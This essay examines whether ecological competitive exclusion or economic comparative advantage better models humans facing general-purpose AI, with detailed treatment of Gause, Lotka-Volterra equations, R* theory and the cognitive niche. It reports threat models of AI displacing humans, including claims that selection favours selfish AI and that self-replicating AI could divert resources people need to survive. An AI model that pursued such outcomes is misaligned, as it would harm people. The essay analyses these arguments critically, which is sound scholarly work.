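# Competitive exclusion and comparative advantage as models of humans facing general-purpose AI

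## The two arguments and the terms they use

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species depending on the same scarce resource cannot coexist indefinitely, because one will use it more effectively and leave too little for the other. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two producers can both gain from trade even if one is worse than the other at every task. Both principles now appear in arguments about general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Some writers infer from competitive exclusion that humans will not survive competition with a more capable intelligence. Others infer from comparative advantage that humans will keep a place in the economy even if AI surpasses them at everything.

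Both camps can suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will do every kind of work better than people. They disagree about what would happen next.

### The argument from competitive exclusion

A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs to persist, together with the species' effect on them. A population's limiting resource is the one whose supply restricts its growth, such as water for a desert shrub that has all the sunlight it can use. Competitive exclusion occurs when one population disappears because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively. Coexistence is a stable state in which each population recovers when it becomes rare, so two species that share a valley this year are not necessarily coexisting in this sense.

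Two bakers in one village can stand in for two species. The village buys two hundred loaves a day, and no one else shops there. One baker makes forty loaves an hour and the other ten, so the fast baker can charge less. Customers, the limiting resource for both shops, gradually move to the cheaper one, and the slow baker closes once sales no longer cover the rent. If the slow baker had sold wedding cakes, which the fast baker never makes, both shops might have stayed open.

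Exclusion removes a competitor from a place, which can be much milder than extinction. Macmillan's biology textbook gives the example of coyotes and foxes, which eat the same small prey. Where coyotes live, foxes den elsewhere. According to *Competitive Exclusion*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, whether one species replaces another depends on whether their niches overlap "too much". The slide adds that competition pushes niches apart as species evolve.

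With those terms in hand, the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Humans get their living through general intelligence. They reason, make tools and cooperate their way to food and safety.
2. General intelligence is one niche.
3. When two populations occupy one niche, the one that uses the limiting resource more effectively excludes the other.
4. General-purpose AI will be the more effective occupant of that niche.

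Conclusion: AI will exclude humans.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted an early version of the competitive exclusion argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec drew an analogy with the northern placental mammals that displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining North and South America. He thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. The robots would not need to attack anyone, because market competition would exclude humans. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford to live.

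In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi argues from human evolution. At least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, and only one remains. Bardi thinks the others disappeared because their niches overlapped too much with our ancestors' niche, not because our ancestors exterminated them. (*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the same possibility, that humans "pulled up the ladder" behind them, and treats the cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance as a matter of debate.) Since then, he argues, humans have been alone in the niche of symbol-manipulating creatures. AI systems now manipulate symbols too, so he applies to them the rule that Georgii Gause demonstrated in 1934 with two species of *Paramecium* in a flask. A commenter under *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*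 goes further, arguing that humans are the last of perhaps a dozen upright, highly social species and will probably go extinct, as *Paranthropus* did, if AI becomes ecologically competitive with them.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry give a similar warning without relying on fossil evidence. They study "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In an announcement by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Szathmáry said such systems might "replace or at least dominate humans". In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI.

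Other writers use the same biology to reach different conclusions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and his co-author Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once fused into the first complex cell. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* notes that bacteria did not vanish when animals and plants evolved. Even Bardi does not fully accept the conclusion, because he expects AI to move mostly into space, where energy is more abundant, and leave humans much of the Earth.

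The argument's claim that humans live by general intelligence is fairly safe, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) supports it by describing human intelligence as working across nearly every kind of problem. But the paper infers that humans fit any niche to themselves instead of adapting to a single one, and an ability that opens many niches is an odd thing to call a niche. The exclusion principle also depends on conditions. According to *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018), the classic explanation of its best-known form, Garrett Hardin's maxim that "complete competitors cannot coexist", assumes that populations grow exponentially.

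The fourth premise is ambiguous about what AI is better at. An AI system can be better than any human at mathematics without being better at turning an acre of land or a unit of energy into more of itself, and the ecological principle concerns only the second ability. Bardi himself notes that biological brains, though slower, need much less energy. So progress on tests of reasoning does not settle whether AI is better in the ecological sense, although an AI that reasons better might well find ways to get more energy too.

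The four lines also leave out the premise that the same resource limits both humans and AI. An objection to a closely related argument shows why this premise matters. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* presents the argument that humans dominate other animals through superior cognition, so a cognitively superior AI would take control from humans. The page also lists the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them. An ecologist would hardly expect them to, since elephants and moths are rarely short of the same resource. Even a large gap in intelligence does not lead to exclusion unless the two sides compete for something.

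### The argument from comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make more of that good from the same inputs than another producer can. The opportunity cost of using an input for one purpose is the value of the best alternative given up. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if the other producer has the absolute advantage.

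Suppose the two bakers now get orders from the whole county, more than the fast baker has time to fill, and the bread needs delivering. In an hour, the fast baker can bake forty loaves or make twenty deliveries, while the slow baker can bake ten loaves or make ten deliveries. The fast baker has the absolute advantage in both jobs. But the fast baker gives up two loaves for each delivery and the slow baker gives up only one, so the slow baker has the comparative advantage in deliveries. An hour of deliveries by the slow baker saves the fast baker half an hour, enough to bake twenty loaves. The slow baker could have baked only ten loaves in that hour, so any hourly wage between ten and twenty loaves leaves both of them better off.

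Applied to AI, the argument has this form.

1. Every producer has limited time or equipment, so taking on one task means giving up another.
2. Unless the two producers face exactly the same trade-offs between tasks, the weaker one has a comparative advantage in at least one of them.
3. Both producers can gain if each does the work in which it has the comparative advantage and they trade.
4. However capable AI becomes, it will always have some limit of its own, such as the supply of computing chips.

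The conclusion of the comparative advantage argument is that AI owners will always be better off buying some work from humans, so humans will keep a place in the economy.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may someday beat humans at every conceivable task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He bases this on what he calls a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. His example is computing power, which AI needs and human brains and muscles do not. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* draws the same contrast between human time and AI's computing power, and credits David Ricardo with first formally stating the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Maxwell Tabarrok defends a related claim in *AGI will not make labor worthless*.

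Smith claims less than many of his readers supposed. When he republished the essay two years later, he added a preface stressing that good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed, and that they depend on AI facing limits that humans do not face. The first three premises are close to arithmetic, but the fourth is therefore, in a sense, a forecast about chips and data centres.

The words "a place" raise a bigger difficulty. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise total output. It does not determine what anyone gets paid, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, and the wage for human labour could fall below subsistence cost, the price of the food, energy, land and goods a person needs to stay alive. Several people who accept the argument's logic hold this view. In *What about the horses?*, Tabarrok describes Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett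 as agreeing that AI will not make human labour worthless but contending that it may make that labour worth less than a person's subsistence. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky questions a more basic assumption, objecting that the standard calculation presumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but they were not always worth feeding.

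### Three outcomes

At least three bad outcomes should be distinguished, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. People on both sides often write as though humans must either die out or thrive.

The first is extinction, after which no humans are alive. Moravec had this in mind when he wrote of humans "squeezed out of existence".

Humans might instead survive in reduced numbers, as chimpanzees and bonobos do in what Bardi calls a small foothold in African forests. Horses also survived after engines replaced them, though *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts their decline since 1890 at 40 percent worldwide and 90 percent in Europe. Bardi expects a smaller human population in a world that humans and AI have stripped of most easily mined minerals, and he thinks the numbers could fall without exterminations.

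In the third outcome, humans survive, perhaps in large numbers, but without income from work or without influence over what happens to them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a growth model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate human work, and labour's share of total output approaches zero. Almost everything produced would then go to whoever owns the machines, though wages could still be decent if the economy had grown enough. People could also have a good income without influence. Moravec thought governments might tax robot industries and support people "in high style" for a long while, which would leave those people wholly dependent on the tax.

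Some authors are careful about these distinctions. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), which looks for historical base rates, lists human extinction and capture by AI as different events. The second-species argument is looser, because its evidence includes humans driving animals extinct, while its conclusion is that humans lose control over the future.

Economic irrelevance could lead to extinction. A *Scientific American* article describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One spends its resources on keeping its humans happy and the other on growth. In time, the second may take over the first and then get rid of its own humans. The article takes an evolutionary view, but it recommends that humans try to stay economically relevant, which the economists expect to happen anyway.

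Neither argument fully establishes the outcome its supporters want. Exclusion shows at most that humans would lose wherever they and AI depend on the same limiting resource. Humans could still survive elsewhere, as foxes do by living where coyotes do not. Comparative advantage shows that someone would gain by giving humans work, but the wage could be too low to live on. Both conclusions can be true at once, since a person could have a comparative advantage in some task and still be unable to afford food.

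### What each party runs short of

The bakers' skills were the same in both stories. When the village bought two hundred loaves a day, both shops ran short of customers, and the better baker ruined the worse one. Once the county's orders came in, the better baker ran short of hours instead, so the worse baker became worth hiring. This suggests that the choice between the two models depends on whether each party is limited mainly by something of its own or by something both need, rather than on how far AI surpasses humans.

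Sources disagree about which resources humans and AI share. Smith treats computing power as a limit on AI alone and energy as a resource that both share. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, which reports on the work of Müller and his co-authors, lists computing power, energy and data as shared resources. It also reports their warning that self-replicating AI would eventually divert what humans need to survive. Both classifications are defensible, because people use computing power but don't need it to stay alive.

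The harder problem is that a limit specific to AI may depend on resources humans also need. Chips need factories, electricity and land. Smith concedes that if getting more computing power took only more energy, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He doubts this is the case, because the rising cost of chip factories reflects bottlenecks in other resources, which can't be used to feed people. His preface nevertheless calls for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy humans need.

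## When competitors exclude each other and when they coexist

Coexistence means that each population recovers when it becomes rare. Ecologists can therefore test for it without ranking the competitors by ability, by asking whether each species would grow back from a few individuals while the other remained abundant.

### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause examined whether two species could share one food supply indefinitely. He put twenty *Paramecium aurelia* and twenty *Paramecium caudatum*, both single-celled animals that eat bacteria, into a small tube of salt solution with a fixed dose of one kind of bacterium. Every day he spun the tube so that the animals sank, then replaced the old liquid with fresh food. He also removed a tenth of the population each day, counted the animals in the sample and destroyed them.

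Since *P. caudatum* is the larger animal, Gause compared the species by volume instead of by number. In one version of the experiment, when each species lived alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. Each figure is the species' carrying capacity, written K, which is the population it reaches by itself in a given environment. When Gause doubled the bacteria, both figures roughly doubled, which is good evidence that food was the limiting resource.

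When the two species grew together, *P. aurelia* had reached about 65 units and *P. caudatum* about 25 by the fifth day. A unit of *P. caudatum* eats 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so its 25 units used as much food as 41 units of *P. aurelia*. The total was equivalent to 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what that species reaches alone. The animals were now eating everything Gause gave them, so neither species could grow except at the other's expense. Because *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, it regained its own loss and part of *P. caudatum*'s share after each daily removal, until *P. caudatum* was gone. Gause got the same result in every repeat under these conditions.

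The winner may change with the conditions. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth* that *P. caudatum* could multiply faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Wastes from the bacterium in the earlier tubes had held *P. caudatum* back. Temperature can matter as much as food. A lecture from Weber State University describes two species that switch between winning and losing when the temperature rises from 29.1 to 32.3 degrees.

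*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a different relative, *P. bursaria*. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* traces this result to a French monograph that Gause published in 1935, though textbooks tend to print it beside the exclusion result. The usual explanation is diet. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence*, *P. aurelia* shared *P. caudatum*'s main food, the bacteria floating in the tube, whereas *P. bursaria* lived chiefly on yeast. Other factors may have contributed. *P. bursaria* also carries green algae that make sugars, and Gause suspected that it released chemicals harmful to its competitors.

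### Hardin's maxim

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant roughly that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually die out there. He added that no two competing processes ever run at precisely the same rate, so in practice one population always dies out. Hardin said he had deliberately chosen four ambiguous words for his maxim because nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits.

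He illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their savings. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. The confiscations represent an environment's limited resources, and Gause's daily removal of a tenth played a similar role in his tubes.

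Hardin had geological time in mind because small differences compound slowly. If the bank pays interest once a year and both depositors start with the same amount, the favoured one needs more than 23,000 years to hold ten times as much as the other. A tiny advantage therefore decides the outcome only if nothing else changes for a very long time.

### The two-species equations

Gause compared his results with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed. They start from a species growing alone. A small population grows at a rate r per head, growth slows as the environment fills, and it stops at K. A competitor fills some of the same room. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, write the pair of equations in essentially this form, where N is the number of individuals:

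Growth of species 1 = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁]

Growth of species 2 = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂]

The competition coefficient α₂₁ measures how much one individual of species 1 depresses the growth of species 2, compared with one individual of species 2. If α₂₁ is 0.1, ten individuals of species 1 depress that growth as much as one individual of species 2 does. If α₂₁ is 0, species 1 does not depress the growth of species 2.

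Now suppose species 1 has the place to itself, at K₁, and a few individuals of species 2 arrive. N₂ is close to zero and N₁ equals K₁, so the growth of species 2 per head is

r₂ × (1 − α₂₁K₁ / K₂).

This is positive only if α₂₁K₁ is smaller than K₂. Species 2 can therefore recover from rarity only if **α₂₁ < K₂/K₁**. Swapping the two species gives the condition for species 1, **α₁₂ < K₁/K₂**.

When both conditions hold, each species grows when rare, so the two coexist. When only one holds, the species that can invade excludes the one that cannot. When neither holds, the species with a sufficient head start excludes the other.

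Ecologists often summarise coexistence by saying that each species must limit itself more than it limits the other, which is exactly what the model requires. Every additional member of species 1 cuts its own species' growth rate by 1/K₁ of the maximum, and that of species 2 by α₂₁/K₂. Species 2 can invade when α₂₁/K₂ is smaller than 1/K₁, which is the condition above in another form. Stevenson (2022), drawing on the ecologist Peter Chesson, presents the same test as the mutual invasion criterion in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*.

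We can check this against Gause's own figures, with *P. aurelia* as species 1 and *P. caudatum* as species 2. Gause estimated the coefficients from food consumption alone, as α₁₂ = 1.64 and α₂₁ = 0.61, which are the ratios of the two carrying capacities. With those values the equations favor neither species, and a small difference can decide the outcome. The daily removal tipped the balance against *P. caudatum*, which bred more slowly and so had more trouble replacing its losses. If we treat the removal as a steady loss of a tenth a day, it lowers the carrying capacities to about 96 for *P. aurelia* and 56 for *P. caudatum*. *P. caudatum* could then have recovered from rarity only if α₂₁ had been below about 0.58, and it was 0.61.

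### How scale can exclude

Take a pair with much less overlap. Species 1 has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and species 2 of 200. The coefficients are α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 0.1. Species 2 needs α₂₁ to be below 200/1,000, or 0.2, and it is. Species 1 needs α₁₂ to be below 5, and it is. Both can invade, so they coexist. To find where they settle, set the growth of each to zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 900 / 0.95 ≈ 947

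N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 100 / 0.95 ≈ 105

Next, raise K₁ and leave everything else alone.

| K₁ | Species 2 survives if α₂₁ is below | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 947 | 105 |
| 1,500 | 0.13 | 1,474 | 53 |
| 1,900 | 0.105 | 1,895 | 11 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 2,500 | 0 |

Once K₁ reaches 2,000, species 2 cannot recover from rarity, and above that it dies out. Neither coefficient has changed, so the exclusion results from species 1's larger numbers rather than greater similarity between the species. Each member of species 1 still takes up only a tenth of a place that species 2 could have used, but 2,000 of them take up all 200 places.

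Likewise, a small overlap between humans and machines would not by itself protect humans from a very large population of machines. But the example assumes that α₂₁ stays at 0.1 as species 1 grows, so that every extra member uses something species 2 needs. That need not be true. If the extra members lived entirely on a resource of their own, the average effect per member of species 1 on species 2 would fall as species 1 grew, and species 2 could survive.

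Chesson's later work separates these two influences. He distinguishes niche differences, which make each species limit itself more than its rival, from fitness differences, which make one species the stronger competitor overall. (Fitness here means average competitive strength in the shared environment, with nothing implied about health or intelligence.) For the Lotka-Volterra equations, niche overlap is

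ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁)

and the fitness ratio is

(K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

The species coexist if the fitness ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 0.22, so they coexist when the ratio is between 0.22 and 4.47. The ratio starts at 2.24. Doubling K₁ doubles it to 4.47, exactly the upper limit, without changing ρ. For Hardin's complete competitors, ρ equals 1, so the range shrinks to a single point and any fitness advantage lets one species exclude the other.

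There seems to be no general figure for how much overlap prevents coexistence. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, studied the same equations with many species arranged along a niche axis, such as prey size. Depending on how quickly competition weakened with distance along the axis, they got a continuous spread of coexisting species, widely spaced survivors, or tight clusters with gaps between them. Chance also affects how long species coexist. Badali and Zilman added random births and deaths to the two-species model. When overlap was incomplete, the expected time before one species died out by chance grew exponentially with population size, so large populations were safe in practice. That time grew much more slowly with complete overlap, and one species could drift to extinction even though neither had an advantage.

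### The lowest level a species can live on

The coefficients α and K describe the result of competition but don't specify what the species compete for. David Tilman's resource theory, developed largely with algae, models the resource explicitly. R* (pronounced "R-star") is the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain itself. The population grows and draws the resource down when the level is above R*, and shrinks when the level is below it. When one resource limits several species in a constant, well-mixed environment, the species with the lowest R* reduces the resource below the level the others need, and they die out.

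A common formula makes growth per head equal to μR/(k + R), where R is the amount of resource, μ is the fastest possible growth rate and k is the amount of resource that gives half that rate. If a population loses a fraction m of its members each day, births balance losses at

R* = km / (μ − m).

Suppose species A can grow at 1.0 a day and has k = 6, while species B can grow at only 0.5 a day but has k = 1. With daily losses of 0.25, A needs a resource level of 2 and B needs only 1, so B wins even though A grows twice as fast when the resource is plentiful. If daily losses rise above 0.4, A wins instead. Neither speed nor efficiency is an advantage in every environment, so predicting the winner requires knowing the rate of loss.

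Ecologists can measure R* by growing each species alone, so they can predict the outcome before the competitors meet. In one of Tilman's tests, the alga *Synedra* reduced silicate to a lower level than *Asterionella* could, and displaced it when he grew them together. *Asterionella* did coexist with another alga, *Cyclotella*, when phosphate limited one of them and silicate the other. This difference allowed them to coexist even though both needed both nutrients and a list of their requirements would have shown complete overlap.

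*Ingredients for protist coexistence* extends the test to Gause's *P. bursaria*, grown against two other bacteria-eaters with and without the green algae that live inside it. *P. bursaria* coexisted with its competitor when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when it didn't. Both results agreed with the R* values from separate cultures, as one would expect if the algae supply their host with extra food. However, one competitor's numbers varied widely, in a way that suggested chemicals from the *P. bursaria* culture were affecting it.

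### Routes to coexistence

Forests and lakes hold far more species than they would if exclusion were the usual result. The classic field example is Robert MacArthur's 1958 study of five warbler species that all ate insects in the same spruce forests of the northeastern United States. MacArthur divided the trees into zones and timed how long the birds spent in each. Cape May warblers fed mostly near the outer tips at the top, bay-breasted warblers in the interior at middle height, and myrtle warblers lower down. The species also hunted in different ways. Ecologists call this niche partitioning, the division of food, space or time between species, which reduces competition. When one kind of warbler becomes common, it uses up the insects in its own part of the tree first, so it limits itself more than it limits the other species.

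It is harder to see how drifting algae could divide up a lake. G. Evelyn Hutchinson named this problem the paradox of the plankton in 1961. Dozens of species live together in well-mixed water, even though they need much the same light and nutrients and the nutrients run very short in summer. His main answer, which Stevenson quotes, was "a permanent failure to achieve equilibrium". If conditions change about as fast as exclusion proceeds, they stop favoring the winning species before it has eliminated the others.

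Stevenson tested this in a simulation where two species of forager shared a grid of renewable food and differed only in how readily they bred. In constant conditions, the faster breeder always eliminated the slower one, after an average of 654 or 1,223 generations depending on how fast it bred. With summers and winters, both could persist. The slow breeders stored enough food to get through the winter, and the fast breeders recovered quickly from very low numbers in spring. But Stevenson found coexistence only in a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. A changing environment seems to help only when each species has a period that favours it and a way to survive the rest of the time.

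Predators can also allow competitors to coexist if they limit whichever one would otherwise take over. In one laboratory system, a bacterium displaced another at every flow rate the researchers tried, but the two coexisted once the researchers added a protozoan that ate both.

Space can also help species coexist by putting some individuals out of reach. Gause showed this with a predator and its prey rather than with competitors. In a uniform tube, the predator *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When he left sediment at the bottom, where *Paramecium* could shelter, the results varied from tube to tube. After two days the predators had eaten all the prey in four of thirty tubes, and both species were alive in the other twenty-six. In a separate set of twenty-five tubes, eight held only prey after six days. Gause also noted, in *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic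 Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals*, that predator and prey would keep fluctuating if new individuals could enter from outside. Among competitors, the equivalent of a refuge is a place or a supply that the stronger species cannot use. A weaker competitor can also survive by reaching empty patches sooner.

All these routes satisfy the condition that Hardin quoted from the ecologist A. J. Nicholson, that each species must have an advantage over the others in some factor that controls its numbers. A difference that gives no such advantage is not enough, as when a species with distinct plumage is running out of food.

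### The charge of circularity

The competitive exclusion principle is hard to disprove. If two similar species live together for years, a believer in the principle will say they must differ in some unnoticed way, and will keep looking until a difference turns up. One always will, because no two species are identical. (Paul DeBach's definition, reproduced on a UC Riverside page on biological control, applies the principle to identical niches while accepting that all species differ biologically.) If one of the species dies out, the believer counts that as confirmation too. As Simha (2022) points out, the principle requires ecologists to find a difference behind every case of coexistence. Lamont Cole's reply to Hardin in *Science*, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), called the principle a "trite maxim" and warned that it might lead people to neglect important evidence.

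Hardin conceded most of this. He thought only theory could establish the principle, and that Gause was wrong to believe he was testing it. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, under which a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody can test that law alone either, because anyone who sees a curved path can infer a force. Physicists test the law together with the rest of mechanics, and Hardin expected ecologists to do the same with exclusion.

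The comparison with Newton is fair, but it sets a high standard, because physicists can calculate the force on a planet without first observing its path. Ecologists would likewise have to measure the limiting resource and each species' use of it before the species compete. Gause had done something like this with two yeasts whose growth stops when alcohol builds up. He measured how much alcohol each produced and used the ratios to forecast the competition coefficients. With some air in the cultures, he forecast 1.25 and 0.80 and observed 1.25 and 0.85. Without air, he forecast a coefficient of about 2.1 and observed about 3.1, and he attributed the difference to other waste products. These forecasts were not circular, because the results could contradict them, and the R* experiments meet the same standard.

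Without such measurements, the principle predicts rather little. Hardin gave only three possible outcomes: the first species eliminates the second, the second eliminates the first, or the two are or become ecologically different. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one, even when those conditions were held fixed. In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause linked the number of species a habitat can hold to its number of niches, which implies that a more varied environment should support more species. Testing this requires a way to count niches that doesn't rely on counting species.

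The principle has also helped biologists decide what to investigate. David Lack, who studied the finches of the Galápagos, at first accepted that the differences between their beaks had no particular importance for feeding. He changed his mind after taking Gause's work seriously, because three species of ground finch shared the same islands and something had to be keeping them from competing effectively. This gave him a good reason to look again at what the finches ate, but it wasn't evidence of what he would find.

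Applying the equations to humans and AI would likewise require independent evidence of what limits each population and how much of that resource each additional machine takes from people.

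## Whether intelligence is one ecological niche

The argument from competitive exclusion treats general intelligence as a niche that humans occupy and AI could take over. Anthropologists have written about a "cognitive niche" since the 1980s, and some of their predecessors had argued that there was room for only one species that lived by culture. Researchers have since tested that claim against fossils. But neither idea can be used in the equations for competition until someone specifies which scarce resource two intelligent species would both need.

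### Living by reasoning

Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, started from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better if it weren't eaten. Fruit is the main exception, because many plants need animals to spread their seeds. Prey evolve speed, armour and burrows, and plants evolve poisons. These defences take generations to change, and most predators evolve ways around them just as slowly. Humans can work out what causes what, plan a series of actions and try it the same day. Tooby and DeVore called such actions "surprise attacks", because nothing in the prey's evolutionary past had prepared it for them.

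They listed the foods that surprise attacks made available, including burrowing animals, roots and tubers, nuts, bone marrow, shellfish, and plants that are poisonous unless processed or cooked. They also thought the speed of human invention explained why so many species died out when people reached new habitats.

*The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) describes this niche as a way of life built on know-how, cooperation between people who aren't relatives, and grammatical language, each of which makes the other two more valuable. Pinker used this idea to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin but thought it could not explain abstract intelligence, because he believed early humans had no use for it. Pinker replied that causal reasoning helped people get food, and that they later extended it to abstract subjects by analogy.

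One of his examples is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They fan smoke inside, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it until his companions could hear the knot. He then laid the vine along the surface to show them where to dig.

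Pinker conceded that the cognitive niche was a "loose extension" of the ecological idea. Biologists often describe a niche by its temperature, altitude and habitat, or by the other species living there. Pinker described the cognitive niche as an opportunity that exists in any environment for an animal able to model the causes and effects there.

It is hard to see how one species could use up an opportunity of that kind. The Yanomamö can run out of armadillos, but not of the trick with the vine. Pinker himself pointed out that know-how is what economists call a nonrival good: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If you teach a neighbour to fish, you still know how to fish, although there may be fewer fish left for you to catch.

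### Living by what others have learned

In *The cultural niche* (2011), Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued that this account gives too much credit to individual cleverness. They accepted that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but said that nobody is smart enough to invent everything needed to survive in even one habitat. In their view, people survive because they inherit tools and practices that earlier generations improved little by little.

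Their best-known evidence comes from King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. John Franklin's expedition, which carried a large library and food for three years, became trapped in the ice there in 1846. When the food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. The Netsilik taught him to make clothes from animal skins, catch seals and handle a dog team, and he and his men survived.

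Inuit have lost such knowledge too. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered all three but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, and the population grew again.

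People may also benefit from practices whose purpose they don't know. Fijian women avoid certain toxic sea animals during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces poisoning, yet they give quite different explanations for the taboo. In experiments with a puzzle box, children copied an adult's steps even when they were visibly pointless, while chimpanzees mostly left those steps out. These findings are some evidence against the theory that useful techniques spread because people understand why they work, though someone may have understood them at the start.

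Boyd and colleagues also deny that easy copying is enough to make a population better adapted. Imitators avoid the effort of finding things out, so at first they do better than people who learn for themselves. As imitators multiply, more of them copy other imitators, and what they copy may be out of date because the environment has changed. Imitation spreads until this disadvantage cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and by then the population is no better off than one without imitators. Culture improves a population's prospects only if people do something more, such as copying selectively or adding small improvements to what they copy.

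(*The origins of human cumulative culture* reverses the usual order of cause and effect. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that a foraging way of life came first, and that advanced cognition evolved because it helped people pass on what they had learned.)

On this account, knowledge can be scarce, and Franklin's men starved for lack of it. But the Netsilik didn't leave them with less knowledge by knowing how to hunt seals, and Amundsen learned the same skills without taking any from his teachers. Competitive exclusion requires one population's use of something to leave less for the other, so a shortage of seals could cause it but a shortage of skill won't.

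### How a better method can still exclude

Intelligence affects competition by changing how scarce food can become before a population declines. Hunters who can find the last few armadillos in a forest can live at a lower density of armadillos than less skilled hunters can. In Tilman's resource theory, armadillos are still the limiting resource, but the better hunters have a lower R*.

A method that opens up new foods may have an even larger effect. Tooby and DeVore suggested that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) divided into several specialists two to three million years ago, some perhaps in meat and others in tubers. They thought this period ended when one branch advanced far enough into the cognitive niche that its "general solution" beat the specialists.

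They didn't give a mechanism, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a specialist needs ten shallow tubers per hectare to find enough food, while a clumsier generalist needs twelve. If both live only on shallow tubers, the specialist reduces them to ten and the generalist starves. Now suppose the generalist learns to dig up deep tubers, which the specialist can't reach, and gets half its food from them. If it finds shallow tubers in proportion to their density, it now needs only six per hectare. Its population then grows until only six are left, and the specialist dies out even though it is better at finding shallow tubers.

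The premise that general intelligence is one niche is therefore wrong as worded, because intelligence is a method of getting resources, not a niche. A defender of the AI argument could more plausibly claim that an intelligent population can reach so many resources that it will probably compete with others for something they need. The defender would then have to identify that resource and show how far the newcomer would deplete it.

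### The single species hypothesis

Long before anyone applied competitive exclusion to AI, biologists used it to argue that only one hominin species could exist at a time. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr argued this in his 1950 paper *Taxonomic Categories in Fossil Hominids*. According to SAPIENS, he placed all human fossils in one genus with three species, each evolving into the next. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had already argued that culture kept human populations from splitting into species, because people could alter their surroundings to suit themselves.

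Mayr's own reason was ecological. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that humans occupy more niches than any other known animal, and that if one species fills every niche open to a "Homo-like creature", it can't split into two. He added that humans seemed "particularly intolerant of competitors", and gave the disappearance of the Neanderthals as an example.

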